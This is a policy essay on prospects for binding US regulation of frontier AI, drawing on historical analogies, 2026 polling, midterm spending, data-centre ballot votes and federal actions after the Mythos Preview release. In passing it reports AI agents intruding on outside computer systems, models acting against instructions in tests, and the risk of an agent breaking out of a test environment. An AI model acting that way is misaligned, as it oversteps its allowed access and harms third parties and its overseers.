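Civil nuclear power is the best-known case of a technology that the United States regulated before anyone used it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned private commercial use and created what NRC's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62* calls "a virtual government monopoly". A 1954 act opened the industry to private firms under the Atomic Energy Commission. NRC's *Our History* notes that the commission had to encourage nuclear power as well as regulate its safety.

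But the first act came a year after the United States had destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs, so it was hardly regulation in advance of harm. Congress wanted to keep the technology secret and build more weapons. It also did not have to take control away from an existing private industry, which it would have to do with AI. The case does show that officials can impose very strict rules for national security without waiting for a consumer movement to demand them.

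Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, is a closer parallel. In the early 1970s, the scientists developing it feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. They agreed to suspend some experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to draft safety principles. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned these into guidelines in June 1976.

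Many people then thought a federal law was certain. Environmental Law Reporter's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977) reported near-consensus that "some form of federal legislation ultimately will control recombinant DNA research", and concluded that it would "likely take final shape very soon". Time's *Doomsday* referred to "the impending federal legislation". The Carter administration's own bill would have licensed laboratories and penalised violations. Some of the disputes have recurred in AI policy. Scientists wanted a federal law to override local rules, and another bill would have made researchers liable for any injury, whether or not they were at fault.

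Congress passed none of these bills. Members introduced at least twelve between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, which attributes their failure to divisions among those who wanted strong penalties, those who trusted scientists and those who preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Johnson (1982) told Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that two major bills got through full committee but never reached the floor. By September 2026, that summer's AI bills had not reached the floor either.

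The fear faded before Congress could agree. Experiments produced no new disease, and by 1978 officials thought the guidelines stricter than necessary. NIH relaxed them repeatedly. Researchers had to follow the guidelines only as a condition of federal funding, so the guidelines were not binding governance. Johnson writes that most companies complied voluntarily, but the National Library of Medicine says federal agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. Some states and cities passed binding rules, and federal agencies later regulated many genetically engineered products under older laws.

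Recombinant DNA is a serious counterexample to the claim that binding governance of AI is inevitable, because informed people made nearly the same prediction about a similarly frightening technology and were wrong. AI may differ in one important way. Ten years of experience made recombinant DNA look safer, while AI models have become much better at hacking and have sometimes acted against their instructions in tests. If people come to think that AI is safer than they feared, the pressure for a law could fade as it did for recombinant DNA.

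### Laws that protect the makers

Congress can also respond to a new industry by protecting it. Section 230, part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, shields internet platforms from responsibility for what their users post. Platforms have far fewer duties than drug companies or airlines, though TechRadar's *Everyone is wrong about AI regulation* exaggerates when it argues that the United States still has "virtually no federal Internet regulations". Congress restricted the collection of children's data online in 1998, for example. The harms platforms cause mostly build up gradually across millions of users, so they rarely produce a focusing event. Software flaws do cause sudden, expensive incidents, but the United States still has no general law on the security of consumer software.

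Dietary supplements are a harder case for the view that visible harm leads to stricter rules. Five years after the L-tryptophan illnesses, Congress passed a law that made supplements easier to sell. Many of the people who lobbied for it were customers who feared losing products they liked. More than a billion people now use AI, and some of them might object to strict rules for the same reason.

The 2005 law on gun makers restricted lawsuits, the main alternative to regulation for holding an industry to account, just as cities were trying to use them. Preempting state AI laws without a federal replacement would have a similar effect. Once companies have such protection, reformers have to overcome those companies' opposition to removing it before they can add any new duty.

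### The cases people forget

People who argue from history tend to start with a famous law and then look for the disaster behind it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) does this when it cites aviation and the 1962 drug amendments in support of AI rules. Suppose a country has 20 disasters, four of which lead to its only safety laws. Anyone who studies those laws will find a disaster behind each one, even though only 20% of the disasters led to a law. A list of laws therefore can't show what usually follows a disaster, which is what matters for AI.

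The steamboats are an example of how this distorts memory. A boiler explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824, and the bill that followed failed in the House. The *Helen McGregor* and *Moselle* disasters also prompted bills, but the three disasters led to only one law. Birkland avoids much of the problem by starting from types of disaster, though four types are too few to give a reliable rate for new technologies.

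Even within one technology, the lesson depends on which episode people choose. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 studies. The early studies often looked at the 1940s, when scientists were warning about the bomb, while more recent ones look at later treaties and inspections.

The selection problem also works in the other direction, because people forget technologies that nobody built. Matthijs Maas makes this point in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He counts 31 to 38 countries that had nuclear weapons programmes, and most of those programmes ended without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons. Many people at the time had thought such technologies inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, but many still need proper study, and some technologies may have failed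 only because they were too expensive or did not work.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, based on research by Jeffrey Heninger, looks more closely at three cases. Italy banned nuclear power by law. Human challenge trials test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers, and ethics boards have kept them rare even when the trials might have saved thousands of lives. Climate scientists and activists stopped most experiments on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, largely without legislation. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident, and opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left men with syphilis untreated. This is some evidence against Hobbhahn's worry that people will forget AI disasters, although campaigners may cite old disasters because they are useful rather than because they changed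 anyone's mind.

Restraint differs from binding governance, and restraint may be harder to achieve with AI than with earlier technologies. Maas notes that countries found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products along the way. AI companies, by contrast, sell every generation of their models. AI Impacts adds that a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine.

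### What history implies for the five claims

Some binding AI law already exists. These cases give a reason to expect more, because even recombinant DNA, which Congress did not regulate, came under state and local rules.

These cases give much weaker support to the claim that every leading country will bind its strongest developers. Congress regulated some dangerous products, ignored others and protected the rest. A disaster makes regulation considerably more likely when a bill is already pending, but a bill can stay pending for years and then fail. The American record better supports calling binding rules likely, if AI keeps causing visible harm, than calling them inevitable.

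The effect of AI rules on what developers do depends heavily on how Congress or a state writes them. An early US steamboat law had no measurable effect, and many more people died in the 14 years before Congress passed one that did. California's SB 53 resembles the earlier law in one respect, because companies write their own safety plans.

History counts most strongly against the claim that rules will come before the worst harm. Steamboat passengers waited 22 years for safety rules after the first deadly explosion, and drug companies had to prove safety only after 105 people had died. Civil nuclear power is the one clear exception, and its rules followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Societies could recover from the other disasters and write better laws afterwards. If people cannot recover from the worst AI harm, they will not be able to write better laws after it.

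These cases offer almost no evidence about rules that bind across borders, because Congress legislated only for the United States. Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, according to the National Library of Medicine, but the NIH had no power to penalise them if they stopped.

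## Whether public demand turns into law

In September 2024, 72% of Americans told the pollster YouGov that they wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points in a year. They were keener to regulate AI than any of the other 39 industries in the survey, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). More than two years later, Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models, which suggests that public demand alone is not enough to produce binding governance.

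### What Americans say they want

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding this view. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down.

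In early October, a poll by the progressive polling project Navigator found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among Republicans, 61% wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who said they love AI. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of voters, published at about the same time, found that 74% favoured regulation by a bipartisan government agency, as MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports. That figure probably overstates support for a real agency, since "bipartisan" is an attractive word and one president would appoint the agency's leaders.

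The results of these polls depend a good deal on wording. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national surveys from 2026, each of which asked a different question. Between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

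"Regulation" is also a vague word, and someone who wants more of it may be thinking of fake videos, chatbots for children or electricity bills. Few pollsters ask about frontier models directly. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025. It asked about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place, and 67% supported the pause while 16% opposed it. The question said that "some experts" had proposed the pause, which may have raised support, and nearly half of the supporters were only "somewhat" in favour. A survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or never be developed at all.

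Public demand for AI regulation extends beyond the United States. Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025 for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. About 70% thought AI regulation was necessary, and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. Some of those countries had AI laws by then, but most did not, so public opinion alone is a poor guide to which governments will legislate.

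### Few people vote on it

The salience of AI, meaning how much weight voters give it when they vote, has changed much more than their opinions about it. When Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 7% included AI in December 2025. The share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, level with crime and taxes. But 61% chose inflation, 44% the economy and jobs, and 41% healthcare.

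There is no good reason to expect AI to keep rising by five points a month and catch up with healthcare in February 2027, because the rise took place during an election campaign and after a run of alarming incidents. Hendrix notes that AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all intruded on other organisations' computer systems in the preceding months.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another poll, in which AI came last of the 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about. An organisation that wants AI to be a major issue commissioned the poll. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier models, started the organisation in September. The two polls are compatible, because an issue can be in the top five for a fifth of the public and still finish at the bottom of a list that contains prices, jobs,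 healthcare and crime.

Even a voter who cares about AI may not know which party to punish. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Trump had a 67% disapproval rating on AI, but an unpopular president might get close to that on any subject.

### Why majorities often lose

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that whether a law passes depends on how widely its costs and benefits are spread, as well as on how many people want it. A person who would gain a little from a law has little reason to spend a day lobbying for it, while a company that would lose a lot of money will hire full-time lobbyists to oppose it.

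| | Benefits spread over many | Benefits concentrated on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs spread over many** | Majoritarian politics: a law passes if most people want it and leaders agree (old-age pensions) | Client politics: the few who gain usually win quietly (farm subsidies) |
| **Costs concentrated on a few** | Entrepreneurial politics: a law needs a skilled advocate, and often a scandal (car safety) | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight and bargain (labour law) |

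Rules on frontier models are in the same category as car safety rules. A handful of developers would pay for the tests and delays, while everyone would get a small, invisible benefit from the lower chance of disaster. Preempting state AI laws without replacing them is the opposite case, called client politics, because the developers would gain a lot and everyone else would lose a little protection.

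Wilson thought the public sometimes wins such fights. In 1965 Ralph Nader, then an unknown lawyer, published a book accusing car makers of selling dangerously designed cars. General Motors hired detectives to look into Nader's private life, its president had to apologise to a Senate committee, and Congress passed a car safety law in 1966. Nader had given a diffuse public a villain and a reason to pay attention, but nobody could have predicted from polls about car safety when the law would pass.

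The classification also depends on what people think the costs are. If developers persuade voters that strict rules would make services more expensive or give China the lead in AI, the costs will no longer seem concentrated. Judging by the AP-NORC figures, developers have not yet persuaded them.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied whose preferences influence federal policy. They used 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each one, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile, and recorded which side the main interest groups took. Once they accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, those of the average citizen had almost no independent effect. Policy also tended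 to stay the same. When about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

The main criticism is that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell which group influenced policy. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time.

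This criticism probably makes the study more useful for predicting AI regulation. There is little sign of a class divide over AI rules, since 62% of frequent AI users also want more regulation. The relevant findings are therefore those on organised groups and the advantage of the status quo, which the criticism about income hardly affects. If AI regulation followed the pattern of the popular proposals in the study, it would have a somewhat less than even chance of being adopted within four years. Metaculus forecasters were a little more pessimistic in June, when they gave a 35% chance of mandatory federal safety checks before Trump leaves office.

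### The case of gun background checks

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. In polls afterward, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. In April 2013 the Senate voted on a more modest bill, which would have extended checks to gun shows and online sales. The bill failed with 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed, even though it followed a disaster and background checks had far more public support than AI regulation has ever had.

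Opponents of the bill cared more than its supporters did. Gun-rights supporters were much more likely than gun-control supporters to donate to a group on their side or write to an official, and senators from rural states knew it. Support was also weaker than the nine-in-ten figure suggested. When background checks went to a popular vote in 2016, Nevada passed them with just over half the vote and Maine rejected them. In 2022, after another school massacre, Congress passed a narrower law that added extra checks on buyers under 21.

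Supporters of AI rules face the same 60-vote threshold in the Senate. But the gun lobby drew its strength from millions of people who would vote on guns alone, and the AI industry has no comparable group of voters. Only 12% of Americans want less AI regulation, and there is no sign that many of them would change their vote over it. The industry does have money, and the 2026 midterm elections were the first large test of how much political influence it could buy.

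### What the industry's money bought

Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums so long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of this came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections, as Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the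 Midterms*.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries by Sledge's count, 42% of it on Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him, and Public First tried to defend him.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | About $15 million from Public First for Alex Bores; more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him | Bores came second |
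| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million, depending on the count, from Leading the Future's network for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; $612,000 from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance against her later | Buckhout lost |
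| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future gained little from Bores's defeat, because the winner, Micah Lasher, has similar views and also campaigned on AI safety. But the race doesn't show that voters reward strict AI policies, since Bores lost with nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Mallory McMorrow, who ran for the Senate in Michigan with an unusually detailed AI agenda, also failed to win the Democratic nomination.

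After the primaries, the networks mostly stayed away from close races. By Sledge's count, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

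The results on 3 November were bad for the AI industry, though less so than the headlines suggested. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But most of the money came from cryptocurrency, including $64 million spent on a single Senate race in Ohio.

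The table above suggests that party mattered more than AI policy. Democrats won four of the five general elections, including the Alabama race, where Public First had backed the Republican. In the fifth, Ricketts faced an independent. AI money on either side did little to save Republican candidates in a bad year for their party.

Industry groups that lose elections can still keep their influence. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) describes how cryptocurrency groups give modest sums to candidates who are certain to win, to reward loyalty. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats. The members who win those seats will be in Congress next year and will remember who helped them. The network also has just over $20 million left.

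### Data centres

Voters had a much clearer way to express their views on data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. On the same day, 41 local measures in ten states proposed restrictions on them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 votes, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*.

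These were places where a project or the prospect of one had already caused a quarrel, so the score overstates national opposition. Still, in an Economist/YouGov poll at the end of May, 60% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community and 24% supported one. Even among Republicans, 52% were opposed (YouGov, 2026).

Wilson's table helps explain why this fight went differently from the one over frontier models. People near a proposed data centre expect it to make noise and raise their bills, so the benefit of stopping it is concentrated on them and they organise. A ballot measure also lets them make the rule themselves, without needing 60 votes in the Senate or a president's signature.

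Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control as voters' reasons for rejecting data centres, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution. These reasons had little to do with dangerous models. A town that bans a data centre has made a binding rule about land, but the developer can still train the same model elsewhere, and nobody has to test it.

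Data centres were also an issue in statewide races. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after demanding a moratorium on them. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Graham, whom she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline".

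### What a Democratic Congress changes

Democrats won control of Congress, which *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes partly to anger over data centres. That anger may well have decided a close race or two. But the president's party nearly always loses seats in midterms, and three times as many people ranked inflation among their top five issues as ranked AI. The result would have looked much the same if voters had turned against Republicans over prices alone.

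The new majority can hold hearings and compel companies to hand over documents. Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", as Stanciuc reports. But the majority cannot easily pass a law on its own, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029 and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

A majority in each party also doesn't guarantee that the two parties will agree. According to Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, House Democrats signalled in the summer that they would strongly oppose one AI bill, partly because they did not want to give Republicans a victory before the election. Republicans may now have a similar incentive not to help a Democratic Congress.

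### Whether the pressure will last

People who expect public opinion to win can point to an advantage that Sandy Hook's campaigners lacked, because their issue keeps growing. Gun violence was much the same problem in 2013 as in 2012, while AI gets more capable every few months. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favourably. Navigator's priority figure tripled within a year, without a catastrophe. The diffuse public also has organised advocates this time, with money from inside the industry, which Wilson's theory would not predict. Politicians have also seen that the industry's spending can't protect them.

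On this view, the long delay since 2024 is unsurprising because hardly anyone was voting on AI then. The YouGov figure of 72% measured what people preferred, and pressure from voters is only now beginning.

The doubters can accept nearly all of this and still expect no law on frontier models. Voters tell politicians that they are worried about AI, but politicians choose which worry to address. Jobs are the obvious choice. Seven in ten people in the Quinnipiac poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 80% in a Milken Institute–Harris poll wanted the government to start preparing for AI's effect on work, which Fortune (2026) called the issue that matters most. Electricity prices and children's use of chatbots are even easier to address, because the harm is familiar and legislators can show constituents what the law did. A member of Congress who had voted for retraining grants, cheaper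 electricity and age limits could truthfully tell voters that they had acted on AI.

Navigator's figures support the doubters' case less than they might expect. When asked for their top two concerns about AI, 44% of people chose safety and security, while 35% chose the economy and 35% chose the effects on society. But the safety and security category included scams and cyberattacks as well as dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, so the result doesn't show how many people were thinking of frontier models.

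A legislature can pass laws on both the immediate and the more distant harms of AI. In autumn 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which covers frontier developers, and about two weeks later signed a law on companion chatbots that covers suicide and child protection. But California is a wealthy state with one-party control and a full-time legislature, so Congress may not manage to pass both kinds of law.

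Better evidence should come in spring 2027, when no national campaign will be keeping AI in the news. If more than 20% of people still put AI among their top five issues then, much of the autumn's rise came from concern about AI itself rather than from the campaign. A fall back to August's 11% would resemble the recombinant DNA scare, when Congress waited and the public stopped asking for legislation.

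## How security fears changed United States federal policy in 2026

Binding rules can come from officials' own fears as well as from public demand, and when officials are frightened it matters less how many people base their vote on AI. The Trump administration is the best test of this so far, because it began 2026 opposed to regulating AI. It had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, published a plan for removing rules it thought held the industry back, and fought state AI laws. By December 2026 it had a scheme for seeing new models before their release and had persuaded six leading companies to promise outside safety audits, but it had still not imposed a binding rule on frontier developers as a group.

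### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it generally, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems first. No law required Anthropic to do this. Outside tests supported its claim about the model's abilities, which a sceptic could otherwise have dismissed as marketing, since an AI company gains from a reputation for powerful products. In the same month, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute.

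In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the American debate on AI policy to this announcement. Trump's officials had spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security, and had dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to override state laws on it. Hacking was probably the danger most likely to change their minds, because intelligence and defence agencies already employ thousands of people to guard against it, and an official can take it seriously without accepting any theory about AGI.

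The government could also test such models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that examines models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024, when Biden was president and the centre had a different name. The agreements give officials an early look at what a model can do. But no developer is legally required to sign one, and CAISI cannot keep a model off the market even if it does badly in a test.

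Trump postponed an executive order on frontier models that he was due to sign on 21 May, and signed a weaker one on 2 June. According to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the government will develop a classified test of hacking ability, which companies can use to find out whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release, so that "trusted partners" can strengthen their defences.

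The June order gives defenders a head start, on the assumption that the model will be released. In an approval process, officials would instead decide whether the model was safe enough to release. Thirty days is enough to fix some flaws, but probably not enough for a small hospital or water company to replace old software.

The order also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting requirement for AI models. Agencies therefore cannot base a licensing system on the order, but they keep any powers they have under other laws, and Congress can still create a licensing system. So the government could disclaim licensing and, in the same year, order Anthropic to restrict particular models.

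The fact sheet uses "binding" once, to describe the Secretary of Homeland Security's directives on cyber defence, which federal agencies must follow. It also directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Neither measure imposes requirements on companies that train AI models.

The administration's general views explain the order's weakness fairly well. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), published two days after the signing, described the White House as sceptical of placing any strict requirements on companies. Trump has usually justified this scepticism by citing the need to stay ahead of China. Mythos had convinced his officials that a powerful model could be a security problem, but they still thought cooperation with developers would be enough to deal with it.

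### The September accord

Over the summer the administration dealt with companies one at a time. It got OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6 at first to organisations that the government had vetted, and the order to Anthropic led to the shutdown of Fable 5. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June, which would have overridden some state laws. On 23 July, with four cosponsors from both parties, they introduced its core provisions on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* described the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject.

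On 9 September, the AI developer OpenAI wrote to congressional offices urging members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The next day, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. The negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies, federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

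On 29 September, fifteen days after that report, six companies signed the accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump issued an executive order the same day (The White House, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as an alternative to regulation.

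Fear of hacking cannot fully explain this timing, because Mythos was five months old by then. AI agents had since intruded on outside computer systems, which made the danger more concrete. But the administration also faced a Senate bill it might not like and an election five weeks away, with voters' concern about AI rising. The September accord therefore looks like a response to political pressure as well as to the kind of security problem that seems to have prompted the June order. Nobody outside the White House can say how much each contributed.

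On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is a vice chair. The other members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Its report is due around the beginning of February 2027, a few weeks after the new Congress meets.

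By mid-October the Force had a charter and had met for the first time. It told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But as a presidential task force, it cannot fine companies because Congress has not given it that power.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the Force and the six companies agreed to those reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that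 reviews compliance. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every December deadline before any auditing had taken place.

### What the government could enforce

| When | What developers did, or were asked to do | What became legally binding |
|---|---|---|
| From 2024 | Let CAISI test models | Nothing, for a company that chose not to sign an agreement |
| April 2026 | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release | Nothing |
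| 2 June | Give the government up to 30 days' early access | Agencies must set up the tests and the voluntary framework |
| 29 September | Six companies promised controls, audits and board oversight | Nothing in the accord; the executive order binds agencies |
| October | Report rogue behaviour by models | Nothing for developers; the task force must deliver its report |
| 3 December | Six companies accepted deadlines | Nothing |

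Developers had other reasons to comply. The federal government buys their products, and it had already shown that it would issue an order to a single company. A developer that refused a request might face a stricter one, or a statute. This pressure can be strong, but it works best on companies with a lot to lose from a dispute with the government. It would have little effect on a new developer with no federal contracts, or on a foreign one that releases an open-weight model.

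Pressure also depends on who holds office. A later president could stop asking for early access without repealing anything, and the companies could stop giving it. If a statute required early access, Congress would at least have to vote to end the requirement.

Two existing laws make it harder to separate pressure from enforcement. The first is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence. Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs, although critics doubted that the act gave him that power. Trump could have tried the same in June or September. He chose a voluntary scheme even though there was at least an arguable legal case for a partly compulsory one, and that choice is a better guide to his administration's preferences than its statements about Congress.

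The other law is the ban on deceiving consumers, which Ferguson's FTC enforces. In 2011 the commission accused Facebook of deception for breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook had to accept years of outside audits. Missing a deadline under the accord is no offence, but a company that falsely claimed in public to have an independent auditor might be deceiving its customers. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead them about something that mattered to their choices, which is harder for a safety audit than for a privacy setting. Still, the December commitments, unlike September's, are specific enough for outsiders to check.

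### Was this already licensing?

In early December, Hashim and colleagues wrote in the newsletter Transformer that the licensing system in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If they are right, the largest step in any of the new bills has mostly happened already.

In practice, a developer with a strong new model now shows it to the government, waits, and may limit the release if officials are unhappy. The Center for American Progress made much the same point about the voluntary framework. If every major developer acts as if it needs permission, a law requiring permission would change little about a typical release.

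The law would change a good deal in the unusual case where a company releases a model against the government's wishes. Today such a release breaks no general rule, so officials must find some other law to use against the company. Under MONITOR the release itself would be illegal. Licensing is meant for companies that refuse to cooperate, and no company has yet held out under the current approach.

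A licensing law would also restrain the government. The review framework was still unpublished in mid-October and the tests are classified, so developers cannot be sure what they have to do or whether officials treat them all alike. A licensing law would normally set out criteria, and a company refused a licence could ask a court to check that the agency had followed them. Critics who fear that officials will trade approval for favours have more reason to object to the present arrangement than to a licensing law with clear criteria.

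The June order also differs from MONITOR in scope. It identifies models by their hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside it. MONITOR would license advanced models in general. Transformer's remark describes fairly well how the leading American companies behave when they release a model that can hack, but it is wrong about the law, because the June order expressly does not create the licensing that MONITOR would.

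### The three bills

All three bills that the newsletter Transformer compared would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and require tests of advanced models. None would override stronger state laws, which Transformer calls "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Lori Trahan, Democrat |
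| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Power to block | The Commerce Secretary can block a release and issue emergency orders to halt a model | No release without approval | The government can block a dangerous model |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Limits on the pace of development | CAISI can require them | No direct limits | No direct limits |

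Private and government testers both have familiar weaknesses. Private verifiers can hire quickly and pay well, but they may go easy on the companies they depend on for business. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had this problem because boat owners paid them, and the auditors under Trump's accord may have it too. Government evaluators don't need to please a customer, but they must understand models as well as the people who build them, on a government salary. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may also come to see things its way.

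SAFE would have evaluators test a model before a company deployed it internally, as well as before release, while the June order ties early access to wider release. The earlier testing matters because a developer can use a model for its own research for months before selling it. An AI agent that breaks out of a test environment can also do damage even if it has never been on sale.

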